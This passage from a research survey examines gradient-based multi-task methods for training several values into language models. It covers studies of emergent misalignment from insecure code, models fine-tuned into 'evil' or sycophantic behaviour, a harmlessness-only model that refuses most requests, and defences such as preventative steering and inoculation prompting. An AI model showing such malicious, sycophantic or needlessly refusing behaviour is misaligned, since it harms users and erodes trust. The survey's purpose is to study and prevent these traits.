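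The baselines were not well tuned. Hoang and colleagues used equal weights, three epochs of training, and one learning rate for both Llama models and another for both Qwen models. They report no search over weights. The gains are consistent, but all three methods are compared with the same baseline run for each model, so one poor setting could make all of them look good. The smaller Qwen model shows signs of this. Its average score on the five untrained languages fell from 71.2 to 68.1 after balanced fine-tuning, but only to 70.8 with MGDA. Much of MGDA's gain there is a smaller drop from the original score, which a lower learning rate or fewer epochs might also have achieved. The Llama models improved overall with plain fine-tuning and further with conflict correction, so a smaller drop can't easily explain every gain.

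It is also unclear whether reducing conflict caused the improvement. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had severe and persistent conflict between languages, while the larger Qwen model's gradients mostly agreed. Yet Llama gained an average of 1.3 points over the balanced baseline and Qwen gained 1.2. Correcting conflict within blocks also gave nearly the same scores as correcting it across the whole model. The main benefit of correcting within blocks was lower memory use, which fell from 86 to 61 gigabytes for the larger Qwen model.

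### Consequences for preference fine-tuning

The stronger baseline should also apply to joint training on several preferences. With two rewards, such as warmth and honesty, a developer can feasibly try several weights and learning rates, and can also tune the number of training steps and the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The baseline should also put the rewards on a common scale. The methods should then be compared on their whole trade-off curves. If PCGrad produces a more honest but less warm model than equal weights do, a larger weight on honesty may have produced the same result.

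The theoretical limit on weighted sums is different for a language model. In the network that Hu and colleagues studied, each task has its own output, so a wide enough shared layer removes every trade-off. A language model has one output for all objectives. If one reward is higher for refusing a request and another is higher for answering it, they conflict in a model of any size. Even so, if a model could assign any probabilities at all to its responses, every Pareto-optimal trade-off would maximise some weighted sum. This is because the usual reinforcement learning objective is average reward, which is linear in those probabilities, minus a penalty for drift, which in its standard form is convex in them. Real models are less flexible, so weighted sums could still miss some trade-offs, but only because of limits in the network or its training.

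The experimental results are less certain to carry over to preference fine-tuning. Robot control is very different from reinforcement learning on a language model's responses, and Hoang and colleagues leave preference training as an open question. Mueller and colleagues mostly studied image classifiers, but their results still give a reason for caution. Researchers measure spillover on new prompts, and a gradient measured on training examples may predict the training loss well without predicting behaviour on those prompts.

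Single-value training has no weights to tune. But a developer who has gathered honest answers so that gradient surgery can protect honesty could instead add them to the training data and tune their share. A projection method would also have to beat that baseline.

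## Can task affinity show which objectives belong together?

Reweighting losses and correcting gradients both assume that all the objectives share one training run, but a developer can also choose which objectives to train together. With $n$ tasks there are $2^n - 1$ possible groups, so five tasks give 31 groups, and the fifteen values that Arora and colleagues trained give 32,767. Training a large model for every group would be too expensive, so researchers try to predict which groups will work by using task affinity, a measure of how much training on one task helps or harms another.

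### Training every combination of five tasks

With five small vision tasks, it is still possible to test every combination. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) trained 31 networks, one for each possible combination of labelling objects, estimating depth, estimating surface orientation, detecting key points and detecting edges. They repeated this with a larger network, with 5% of the data, and with a different set of tasks. Then they chose the networks that together gave the lowest loss within a fixed computing budget. In all four settings, the best groups beat both a single network for all five tasks and five separate networks.

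But affinity depended on the setup. Training alongside object labelling made edge detection 35% worse in the small network and 28% better in the large one. Across all pairs, the effects in the two networks had a correlation of only 0.08. Some of this may be noise. In the large network, every partner task improved edge detection by 26 to 72%, which suggests that the network trained on edges alone happened to turn out badly.

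The effects could also differ between the two tasks in a pair. Training on surface orientation improved the other task in 15 of 16 pairs, but performance on surface orientation itself tended to get worse. Affinity in joint training showed no correlation with an earlier measure of transfer, in which researchers train a network on one task and then adapt it to another. This calls for caution in work on values, because single-value training is closer to transfer than to joint training.

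Standley and colleagues also tried a faster method, which trains networks only on single tasks and pairs of tasks, then averages the results to predict how larger groups will perform. It worked nearly as well as the full search, but cut training time by only about 45%.

### Measuring affinity with trial steps

Task affinity grouping, or TAG, gets all the pairwise affinities from a single run. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*. It works as follows:

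1. Train all the tasks together in one network.
2. Every few steps, pause and take a trial step on the shared parameters using only task $i$'s loss.
3. Measure how much every other task's loss changes on the same batch.
4. Undo the trial step, repeat with the next task, and then continue normal training.
5. Average the results over the run and choose the groups in which tasks get the most help from their partners.
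6. Train a new network for each group.

The affinity of task $i$ onto task $j$ at one step is the relative fall in $j$'s loss:

$$Z_{i\to j} = 1 - \frac{L_j(\text{after the trial step on } i)}{L_j(\text{before})}$$

If $j$'s loss is 2.0 and a trial step on $i$ lowers it to 1.9, the affinity of $i$ onto $j$ is 0.05. If $i$'s own loss is 0.5 and a trial step on $j$ lowers it to 0.4, the affinity of $j$ onto $i$ is 0.2. For groups of three or more, TAG averages the pairwise affinities onto each task, so a task with affinities of 0.05 and −0.01 from the other two has a score of 0.02.

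Both losses fell by the same amount, 0.1, in this example because, to first order, the change depends on the dot product of the two gradients, which is the same in both directions. For a small, plain gradient step, the two affinities therefore always have the same sign and differ only because TAG divides by different losses. Objective $i$ can help $j$ while $j$ harms $i$ only because of curvature, an optimizer such as Adam, or averaging over steps.

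On nine face attributes from CelebA, the error rates added up to 50.0 points for one shared network and 49.5 for four groups chosen with TAG. Fifty and colleagues also trained all 511 possible groups, and the best choice of four reached 48.6. TAG therefore achieved about a third of the available gain, or slightly more, because the best groups were picked by their test error, which makes their result look better than it is. Making the single network two to four times wider did not help, so the extra parameters from using several networks do not alone explain the benefit.

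On the five tasks that Standley and colleagues had used, TAG's groups had a total loss 10% lower than a single shared network, but only 1.5% lower than separate networks. TAG's main advantage was that it found its groups faster than the pair-based method, by a factor of 22 on CelebA and 11.6 on the five tasks, where it saved about 2,000 GPU-hours.

The best groupings also depended on the training setup. At the original learning rate, the groups that had worked best at twice that rate did 1.2 to 3.2% worse than the best groups. Affinities also changed during training, and at the start all the tasks seemed to help each other about equally. Measuring affinities only in the first quarter of the run led to worse groups than measuring them throughout.

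### The convex guarantee

Fifty and colleagues offer a proof that, if partner $b$ has a higher affinity onto task $a$ than partner $c$ does, one combined step on $a$ and $b$ lowers $a$'s loss more than one on $a$ and $c$. The proof assumes that the curvature of $a$'s loss always lies between two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that the learning rate is at most $1/\beta$, and that all three gradients are equally long. The cosine between the gradients of $a$ and the rejected partner $c$ must also be no higher than:

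$$\frac{\eta}{4}\cdot\frac{\alpha\beta}{\beta-\alpha} - 1$$

They call these conditions fairly mild, but the last one is mild only if the loss has almost the same curvature in every direction. If $\beta$ is ten times $\alpha$, the cosine must be below about −0.97, so $c$'s gradient must point almost directly opposite $a$'s.

Even then, the guarantee can fail. The loss from their worked example, $\tfrac12(x^2 + 10y^2)$, is 7 at the point $(-2, -1)$, where its gradient is $(-2, -10)$. Suppose the learning rate is 0.09, $b$'s gradient is $(2.29, 9.94)$ and $c$'s is $(0, 10.20)$, which meets all the conditions. A trial step on $b$ raises the loss to 20.38 and one on $c$ raises it to 20.39, so $b$ has the higher affinity. Yet the combined step with $b$ leaves the loss at 7.00, while the one with $c$ lowers it to 6.84. The difference in affinity is tiny here, and a larger difference would be safer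 to rely on, since the theory gives little support for trusting small ones.

### What the gradient score misses

Later tests of TAG's affinity score were less favourable. In *Task Grouping for Automated Multi-Task Machine Learning via Task Affinity Prediction*, Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2023) tested it on four datasets with 29 to 139 tasks each. On two of the datasets, the score correlated strongly with the actual gain from joint training, but they did not find it generally useful for prediction. Simple distances between the tasks' training examples were useful on all four.

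*Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, combines gradients with direct measurements in a method called ETAP. Its basic score is the dot product of $j$'s gradient with the step that $i$ would cause, divided by $j$'s loss and averaged over training. This is roughly TAG's affinity without the trial steps. ETAP then trains a few groups in full, fits a curve that converts scores into real gains, and adds a correction based only on which tasks are in the group.

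The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual gains for groups outside ETAP's training data. The last two columns use ten fully trained groups, while the first comes from a separate test.

| Dataset | Gradient score | With fitted curve | With curve and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face attributes | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Electricity transformers | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Molecule binding | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
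| Bus ridership | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The gradient score is clearly informative, but a straight-line fit to it explained only 13% of the variation in gains for faces, 35% for buses and none for molecules. For the transformers, a curve explained most of the variation that the line missed. For faces and molecules, predictions improved because ETAP also took into account which tasks were in the group, and it could learn how membership related to gains only by training some groups in full.

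Better predictions did not always lead to better groups. With a limit of two groups, the groups TAG chose had lower losses than ETAP's on faces and buses, but ETAP did better with three or four.

### A trial-step matrix for values

The same method could apply to values. A researcher would collect preference pairs for each value and set some aside for measurement. Starting from the model to be trained, they would take a trial DPO step on the pairs for one value, such as warmth, record the change in loss on the held-out pairs for honesty, caution and every other value, and then undo the step. For fifteen values, this takes fifteen trial steps and fills a matrix with 210 effects of one value on another.

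If a trial step for warmth raises the honesty loss from its starting value of 0.693 to 0.700, the affinity of warmth onto honesty is about −0.01. A developer could then choose among three responses:

- Pool the data for values that help each other.
- Train values separately if each harms the other.
- Train warmth first and honesty second if warmth harms honesty but honesty leaves warmth alone.

The third option needs a matrix that distinguishes the effect of value A on value B from the effect of B on A. A single plain gradient step at the start of DPO can't provide one, because every DPO loss starts at the same value. Dividing by the loss therefore scales every entry equally, and the matrix is symmetric to first order. After a short trial run of perhaps fifty steps per value with the real optimizer, the two effects could differ. The researcher could also use the trial run to test the model's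 answers, which matter more than the DPO loss.

Task affinity estimates may also need more shared data than preference sets have. For molecules, *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) recommends that two tasks share at least 40% of their compounds, because below 30% the estimates looked like noise. The threshold may not apply to text, but preference sets for different values often have no prompts in common.

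### Why direction matters

Evidence from language models suggests that one-way effects are common. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, fine-tuned models on different mixes of eight question types, all generated from the same neuroscience papers. The effect of one type on another differed clearly from the reverse effect in 14 of 28 pairs for a Qwen model and 13 for a Mistral model. The two effects had opposite signs in three pairs for Qwen and four for Mistral. For example, replacing an average question type with definitions raised Qwen's accuracy on questions that combine several facts by 5.3 points, while replacing it with those combined-fact questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points.

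When a mix included a harmful question type, presenting the same examples in a different order also changed the result. But the effects were fairly stable across Qwen models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92 with the largest model. This differs from what Standley and colleagues found, perhaps because the Qwen models were already pretrained. If values behave the same way, a developer could measure the matrix on a small model. A different collection of papers gave a rather different pattern, though, so new data would probably need new measurements.

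No published study seems to have built an affinity matrix for values from trial steps. The closest is *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, in which Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used full training runs to measure how training on one value affects others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, such as giving honest feedback and avoiding a preachy tone. They trained four base models on 49 of these values, one at a time, once with DPO and once with supervised fine-tuning, and tested every trained model on all 66. Each test scenario forced a choice between two values. A score of 0.25 means training closed a quarter of the remaining gap to always acting on the value.

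Forced choices make some negative effects unavoidable, because choosing one value means giving up the other. A lower score on these choices therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model would show less of that value in ordinary conversation.

Liu and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.89 between each matrix and a version that averages the two directions. This overstates the symmetry, because each average includes the original entry, and even a matrix with unrelated directions would reach about 0.71. The reported 0.89 implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between the directions, compared with about 0.3 for the question types. Effects between values may thus be more mutual than effects between tasks, but a symmetric score would still lose a good deal of information.

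They also have some evidence that the choice of group matters. They trained a Qwen model on each of 64 sets of six values, then inserted a message into the conversation that violated the target values. Models returned to their target values more often when the values in their set had more similar internal representations, with a correlation of 0.43. They measured this similarity from the model's activations, so this result does not show that gradient affinity would pick out the same sets.

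### One assistant cannot be split into groups

TAG works because a vision system can run several networks and take depth from one and edges from another, but a chatbot has to be warm and honest in the same reply. If the affinity matrix shows that these two values conflict, training a separate model for each only postpones the problem of combining them.

Affinities can instead guide how much data each objective gets in a single model. *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities* (2025) proposes a method for this but assumes that affinity is symmetric. In a larger application to 309 fine-tuning tasks, *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) gives no weight to 103 of them because they had strongly negative affinity with almost every other task. That may be sensible for a collection of benchmarks, but a developer cannot drop honesty because it has negative affinity with the other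 values, so the method would need to guarantee each value a minimum share of the data.

Another option is to train specialists and then use them all to teach a single model. *ChemOPD* (2026) does this for chemistry, using the cosine similarity of gradients to decide which tasks each specialist should learn. A chemistry question usually belongs to one task, so the right teacher is clear. But when a user is both upset and mistaken, the warmth teacher and the honesty teacher may produce different replies, and the developer still has to decide how much weight to give each.

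## Do gradients predict which values will shift?

Building an affinity matrix for values requires at least a trial step, and preferably a short training run, for each value. Measuring gradients on the starting model and using them to predict the likely spillovers would take less compute. Several groups tried versions of this in 2026, with mixed results. Most measured a different gradient from the one PCGrad corrects.

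### Activation gradients and parameter gradients

Multi-task optimizers use parameter gradients, but research on values more often uses activation gradients. An activation gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a text. The activations usually come from the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. The list has only a few thousand entries, so activation gradients are much easier to store than parameter gradients. Researchers can also compare them directly with a direction in the residual stream that represents a trait.

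Training changes activations only indirectly, by changing the parameters. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$ to get its output $h = Wx$, and let $a$ be the activation gradient at that output. The gradient for $W$ is then $a x^\top$, and a step on this example changes the layer's output for another input $x'$ by:

$$\Delta h(x') = -\eta\,(x \cdot x')\,a$$

The activation gradient sets the direction of this change, up to its sign, and the similarity of the two inputs scales it. In the same way, the dot product of two examples' gradients for $W$ is a product of two similarities:

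$$(a_1 \cdot a_2)(x_1 \cdot x_2)$$

If examples of warmth and honesty have opposing activation gradients but perpendicular inputs, their parameter gradients do not conflict in this layer. Comparing only the activation gradients would still show a conflict, because it leaves out the inputs.

### Changes in the ranking of 265 values

*Where do LLM values come from* tried to predict how training changes a model's ranking of 265 values. It measured the ranking with 43,960 user queries, each of which implicitly sets two values against each other. For each query, Claude 4 Opus wrote sample responses ranging from strongly opposed to strongly in favour of each value, and another language model used these samples to rate the tested model's answer on both values. The value with the higher rating wins, and a statistical model of paired contests turns the wins and losses into scores. The scores are relative,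 so when one value's score rises, others must fall.

The researchers first followed Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, through its training. Its ranking of values changed most during DPO and during the supervised fine-tuning that taught it to follow instructions. An earlier round of fine-tuning changed it less, and reinforcement learning changed it least, perhaps because that stage rewarded only answers that a program could check. Safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell again during DPO. Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, likewise reports that preference training improved the model's general capabilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

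To predict such changes from the training data, the researchers gave each training example $d$ a vector $u_d$ for the direction in which it should push the model. They tried three kinds:

- The activation gradient, with its sign reversed to give the direction of descent.
- The difference in activations between two responses. For DPO these are the chosen and rejected responses, and for supervised fine-tuning they are the response in the dataset and the one the model would naturally give.
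- The corresponding difference in text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes from the text alone.

The sample responses from the test gave a matching vector $w_v$ for each value $v$. The prediction for a value is its average dot product with the dataset $D$:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} u_d \cdot w_v$$

The researchers used only the ranking of these numbers because a value's vector can contain a generic component that almost any dataset would match. Even the gradient version does not measure gradient conflict, because it compares a gradient with a value direction rather than with another value's gradient.

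Predicted and actual changes correlated positively for most methods and models. Activation differences gave the most consistent signal and worked better for DPO, while text embeddings worked better for supervised fine-tuning. Activation gradients were not the best method for either. Sun, Conmy and Engels reported the highest figure, a rank correlation of 0.741 using activation differences for Olmo's DPO stage, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, an earlier abstract from the same project. They attribute most of the change at that stage to Olmo refusing less often, so the method may have detected one broad shift rather than many separate ones.

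The best argument for using the model's internals to predict value shifts comes from a dataset of buggy code. Training on it lowered some safety-related values, although the text contained only ordinary programming requests. Text embeddings could not predict these changes, but activation differences correlated moderately with them. The model seems to represent buggy code in a way that is related to safety.

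### Where the data-based predictions failed

The researchers trained Olmo with DPO on 16,000 preference pairs, then trained another copy with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. Swapping the labels exactly reverses the gradient at the first DPO step, so a prediction from that gradient must give equal and opposite changes in values for the two runs. The activation differences also change sign. But the swapped labels, which favoured safer responses, produced larger and more predictable changes than the original labels. The researchers conclude that it was easier to reinforce Olmo's existing safety training than to undo it.

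The method also failed on a dataset meant to teach harmlessness. The chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that Olmo would become safer, but it became less safe. The chosen responses were still much less safe than what Olmo would have written on its own. DPO can make such a response more likely while making a better one outside the pair less likely, and this can't be detected from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

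The method also cannot predict how large the changes will be. When the researchers trained only on the half of a dataset that favoured the overall shift, the shift grew, despite there being less data. On the opposing half, the changes were weaker and harder to predict. The researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive" and suspect that their approximations were too simple. The results support the claim that training data can predict value shifts to some extent, but give little reason to prefer gradients for making those predictions.

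Predicting the size of a change may be easier when one knows what to look for. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) examined apparently harmless datasets that shift a model's preference toward a particular item. Its method turns a dataset's representation into a vector, adds it to the model's activations and measures how the model answers a question about that preference. For one dataset, it predicted that the preference for pandas would rise from 13.4% to 25.8%, and after fine-tuning the figure was 30.0%. The method does not need gradients, but a developer would think to test for this preference only if they already suspected it.

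The activation-difference method for DPO comes from data attribution work by Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire checked its attributions by editing the dataset and retraining, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation about which examples mattered, though it tests a change to the data.

### Predicting the effects of single-value training

Liu and colleagues compared similar methods on their runs with values from Anthropic's constitution. Each run trained a single value, so these runs are closer to the original question.

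Before training, the base model wrote responses supporting and opposing each value. The researchers turned these into one vector per value and used the cosine between two vectors to predict how training on one value would affect the other. For the gradient version, they treated the responses as preference pairs and averaged the activation gradient of the DPO loss at one layer. A simpler alternative used persona vectors, which are the model's average activation on responses that show a trait minus its average on responses that show the opposite.

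The two methods based on activations did best of the five tested, reaching a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects. Embeddings of the values' written descriptions reached only 0.05, and embeddings of the example responses fell in between, well above the descriptions. The method closest to comparing parameter gradients fine-tuned the model separately toward the supporting and opposing responses, then took the difference in parameters. It also did worse than the two activation methods.

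A correlation of 0.45 is useful but leaves about 80% of the variation in ranks unexplained. It is also unclear whether the gradients are predictive because they describe the training step. If they were, gradients from the actual DPO training pairs should predict better than gradients from generic examples of the value. When Liu and colleagues tested this on the smaller models, using the training pairs made the gradient predictions significantly worse. Predictions from persona vectors improved slightly, but not significantly. The researchers suggest that the generic responses contrast more clearly. That may be so, but the result also suggests that the activation gradient works here mainly as a description of the value rather than an estimate of what the training data will do.

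Training another model gave much better predictions. When two models from different families or of different sizes were trained on the same values with the same method, their spillovers correlated at 0.87 to 0.94. In an earlier pilot on nine prohibitions, such as not telling white lies, *may research note* reports a correlation of 0.32 for persona vectors and about 0.63 for training a different model. A developer could therefore predict spillovers better by training a small model on each value than by measuring gradients in the large one, though this would take more compute.

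Models with different parameters showed nearly the same spillovers when trained on the same datasets. When Liu and colleagues compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which used different data, the correlations between spillovers fell to between 0.58 and 0.69. The data and the training method therefore seem to matter more than which model is trained. Some of the agreement between models may come from values that rise after almost any training, and those rises would be hard to predict from a cosine between two values.

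### Insecure code and later harmful answers

The methods so far used activation gradients, but Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used parameter gradients in *Follow the Gradient*. They asked whether, in emergent misalignment, the gradients of the insecure training code resemble those of the later harmful answers.

To keep the computation manageable, they measured gradients only in the last four blocks of the network and compressed them heavily. For each layer, they kept one short vector for the output gradients and another for the inputs. To compare two texts, they multiplied the similarity of the output-gradient vectors by the similarity of the input vectors in each layer, then added up the results. This measure therefore includes the inputs, which activation gradients leave out.

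They used two models that other researchers had already fine-tuned on insecure code, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 24 billion. They collected clearly harmful answers from each model and compared the answers' gradients with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. The result is an AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. A value of 0.5 means the scores do not separate the two groups.

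| Model that supplied the gradients | Its family's harmful answers | The other family's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, after fine-tuning | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral, after fine-tuning | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen, before fine-tuning | 0.552 | 0.535 |
| Mistral, before fine-tuning | 0.431 | 0.502 |

The fine-tuned Mistral model shows a strong link between insecure code and harmful answers. The link is weak in Qwen, and it reverses when the harmful answers come from Mistral. An AUC of 0.247 means that the secure example scores higher about three times out of four, so the gradients carry a fairly strong signal in the wrong direction. Reddy and colleagues conclude that gradient representations do not necessarily transfer between models.

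The AUCs from before fine-tuning matter most for prediction, and they are poor. With 6,000 examples in each group, sampling error in the code examples would rarely move the AUC by more than about 0.01. The values of 0.552 and 0.431 therefore probably reflect real differences, but in opposite directions. Mistral had the strongest link after training, yet secure code would have looked like the greater risk based on its gradients before training. Smaller Qwen models that had not been fine-tuned had AUCs between 0.507 and 0.590, so changing the model's size did not help much.

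Gradients taken after training are weaker evidence because they describe the next training step, and training has already ended. The reference answers also come from the fine-tuned models, so a developer would not have them before fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned models had also trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, which could itself make the two groups' gradients differ. Comparing both groups with harmless answers from the same fine-tuned model would help check this. If insecure code scored higher there too, the link would have little to do with harm. The study supports the claim that gradients describe a spillover after it has happened, at least in Mistral, but its own control is evidence against the claim that they predict one.

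The same researchers also used gradients to filter a general fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. They removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses, and models trained on the rest were safer. The reported improvement of up to 22% is a relative fall in the failure rate on one test, equal to about 11 percentage points. The gradients came from a small model that had not trained on the dataset, so this result is better evidence than the insecure-code experiment that gradients can predict the effects of training. However, the researchers changed the training data, and they chose what to remove by comparing it directly with examples of the behaviour they wanted to avoid.

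### Preventative steering and inoculation prompting

A causal test has to change the gradient. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Shifting the Gradient* while studying two methods that keep a model from picking up a bad trait from its training data. Preventative steering adds the trait's persona vector to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. Inoculation prompting adds a trait-eliciting instruction to the training prompts and leaves it out later. With both methods, the model already shows some of the trait during training, so training may push it less toward learning the trait.

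In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on malicious advice. A language model then scored its answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. The average was 91.7 without any defence, 33.3 with preventative steering and 31.6 with inoculation prompting. Grant and colleagues measured the average cosine between the persona vector $v$ and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations $h$:

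$$\bar C = \mathbb{E}\left[\cos\left(-\nabla_h L,\, v\right)\right]$$

A positive cosine means that training pushes toward the trait. Before training, the cosine was 0.012 without a defence, −0.021 with steering and 0.002 with inoculation. These values are small, but each is an average over the tokens of 200 training sequences, and without a defence, the cosine with a random direction was close to zero.

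It is fairly easy to see why steering reverses the push. Steering adds $\epsilon v$ to the activations at every token, where $\epsilon$ is its strength, so the chain rule gives:

$$\frac{dL}{d\epsilon} = \sum_t \nabla_{h_t} L \cdot v$$

A little steering toward "evil" helps the model predict the malicious text, so the loss falls. The loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75, well below the usual setting of 2. Beyond the minimum, the activations overshoot the level that best predicts the text, the loss rises, and gradient descent pushes back against the vector. Inoculation prompts also lowered the loss on the malicious text, but they left gradient descent's average push near zero.

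### Forcing and removing the trait component

Grant and colleagues then altered the activation gradient directly, at every layer and token, for one pass through the data. They either removed its component along the persona vector or forced that component to push toward or away from the trait.

| Training data | Unaltered | Forced away | Forced toward | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
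| Normal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |

Doing the same along a random direction had almost no effect. The gradient's direction along the persona vector can therefore cause a model to acquire the trait or prevent it from doing so, and is not merely correlated with the trait.

But forcing the sign can also create a signal that the data did not contain. Normally some tokens push toward the trait and others push away from it, so much of their effect cancels out. Forcing every token to push the same way removes this cancellation. Training on normal, non-malicious text with a forced push toward the trait made the model almost completely "evil". This push also reduced the coherence of the answers from 89.4 to 31.0, and forcing in either direction ruined the model if it continued beyond one pass.

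Removing the component is much closer to gradient surgery, but it lowered the score only from 90.0 to 89.6. The model could apparently learn the trait just as well from the remaining gradient. A persona vector is only one direction in each layer, and the trait may also depend on other directions.

Removing the component also affected the two defences differently. Under preventative steering, the score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, so the defence weakened but did not disappear. Under inoculation prompting, the score went from 1.2 to 1.1. Inoculation therefore does not depend on this part of the gradient, although inoculation does shift that part.

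The experiment supports a narrow version of the claim that changing gradients removes a spillover. A strong enough push in the opposite direction can block a trait, but deleting the part of the gradient that points toward it does not. The defences also had side effects. When every malicious training response was in capital letters, an undefended model used capitals 99.4% of the time, compared with 50.8% under steering and 54.8% under inoculation. Stronger settings blocked the malicious trait almost completely, but they also blocked the capitals. If capitals were a value the developer wanted to teach, neither defence would meet the requirement that the model learn its target as well as before.

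### Predicting whether a defence carries over

Grant and colleagues also used the initial gradients to predict, before testing it, whether the persona vector for one trait would protect against another. At high strength, the "evil" vector turned the gradient against both evil and sycophancy, with cosines of −0.037 or lower. The sycophancy vector turned it against sycophancy only, and the gradient's cosine with the "evil" direction stayed positive, at 0.007. The "evil" vector should therefore protect against both traits, and the sycophancy vector only against sycophancy.

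The results after training matched. On malicious data, the sycophancy vector lowered the "evil" score only from 91.7 to 81.4. On sycophantic data, the "evil" vector lowered the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2. The cosine between the two persona vectors could not have predicted this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

In wider tests, covering six traits in the main Qwen model and "evil" in three other models, steering always turned the gradient against the trait, but a larger shift did not mean a stronger defence. For hallucination, the shift was large, but the score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. In a Llama model, steering left the "evil" score at 55.8, while inoculation reduced it to 0.9 with a smaller shift.

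The sign of the undefended gradient could also mislead. In the main Qwen model, the gradient initially pointed very slightly away from sycophancy, yet training on sycophantic data still produced a score of 94.1. In a smaller Qwen model, it pointed away from hallucination, and the score after training was 99.2. Both predictions failed even though they were the easiest kind, since the training data showed the trait directly.

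The cross-trait test is still good evidence for prediction, because measurements from the untouched model correctly indicated which defence would carry over. But the test involved only two traits, and the measurements were used to predict the effect of adding a vector during training. It did not test whether gradients can show in advance that training a model to be warm will make it less honest.

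## Does correcting gradient conflict help when several preferences are trained together?

Multi-task optimizers suit joint training better than single-value training because in joint training each objective already has its own gradient. Three recent methods adapt MGDA, CAGrad and PCGrad to joint training on preferences, and all three reportedly achieve better trade-offs than their baselines. However, much of the improvement seems to come from rebalancing the objectives rather than from removing conflict. Only one of the three studies compares its main method with a weighted sum at several weights. In a broader comparison, some objectives interfered strongly with each other even though their gradients hardly conflicted.

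### GAPO and the length of gradients

MGDA uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients, which favours objectives with small gradients. Those may be the objectives on which the model has least left to learn. To correct this, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, divide each gradient by a power of its own length before applying MGDA:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i \rVert^p}$$

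The method is called GAPO. With $p = 1$, all the gradients become equally long. With $p = 2$, the longest gradient becomes the shortest, so MGDA favours the objectives that had large gradients. To save memory, GAPO computes the weights from the last layer's gradients only.

For two objectives, setting $p = 1$ reduces MGDA to little more than adding the two gradients after rescaling them to the same length, because the shortest weighted average of two equally long vectors is always their midpoint. The update formula in the paper's appendix applies the weights to the original losses without rescaling. If the code follows that formula, GAPO with $p = 1$ is an ordinary sum of the losses with equal weights.

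Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with PPO on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives average reward-model scores, where higher is better. Safe RLHF is an earlier method that maximizes helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. Fast RL uses a weighted sum that starts with equal weights and adjusts them during training.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
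|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 |

The model trained only for helpfulness became far more harmful, and the one trained only for harmlessness refused most requests. GAPO scored higher than MGDA on both helpfulness and harmlessness, with the larger gain on harmlessness. The reward models that produced these scores also guided the training, so some of the gain may reflect their quirks. However, GPT-4o also rated GAPO with $p = 1$ above Safe RLHF on a separate set of prompts.

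The table doesn't include a weighted sum with tuned fixed weights. Li and colleagues made that comparison only for a variant called P-GAPO, which rescales the gradients to equal length and then adds them with weights chosen by the user. They tried four weights on helpfulness. P-GAPO did better at 0.4 and 0.6, and the ordinary weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. P-GAPO does nothing special when gradients conflict, so its advantage at the balanced settings must come from the rescaling.

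### RACO and capped corrections

In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) combine CAGrad with DPO. Each objective has its own preference pairs and its own DPO loss, and the user gives it a weight $w_i$. Their method, RACO, starts from the weighted gradient $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$. CAGrad then proposes a correction with coefficients $p_i$ to help the objective that is improving least, and RACO caps each coefficient at the user's weight:

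$$g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0 \rVert\,\frac{\tilde g}{\lVert \tilde g \rVert}, \qquad \tilde g = \sum_i \min(p_i, w_i)\, g_i$$

The cap matters most when the weights are unequal. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, CAGrad may apply most of its correction to the objective the user cares about less. The cap limits that objective's coefficient to 0.2.

The first test used summaries of Reddit posts. One objective was quality, as judged by people, and the other was conciseness, for which the shorter summary always won. Chen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Using five weights from 0.2 to 0.8, they compared RACO with a weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, which adapts the weights during training. RACO had the best trade-off curve for both models. With the Llama model and a quality weight of 0.8, all three methods improved quality, but only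 RACO also improved conciseness.

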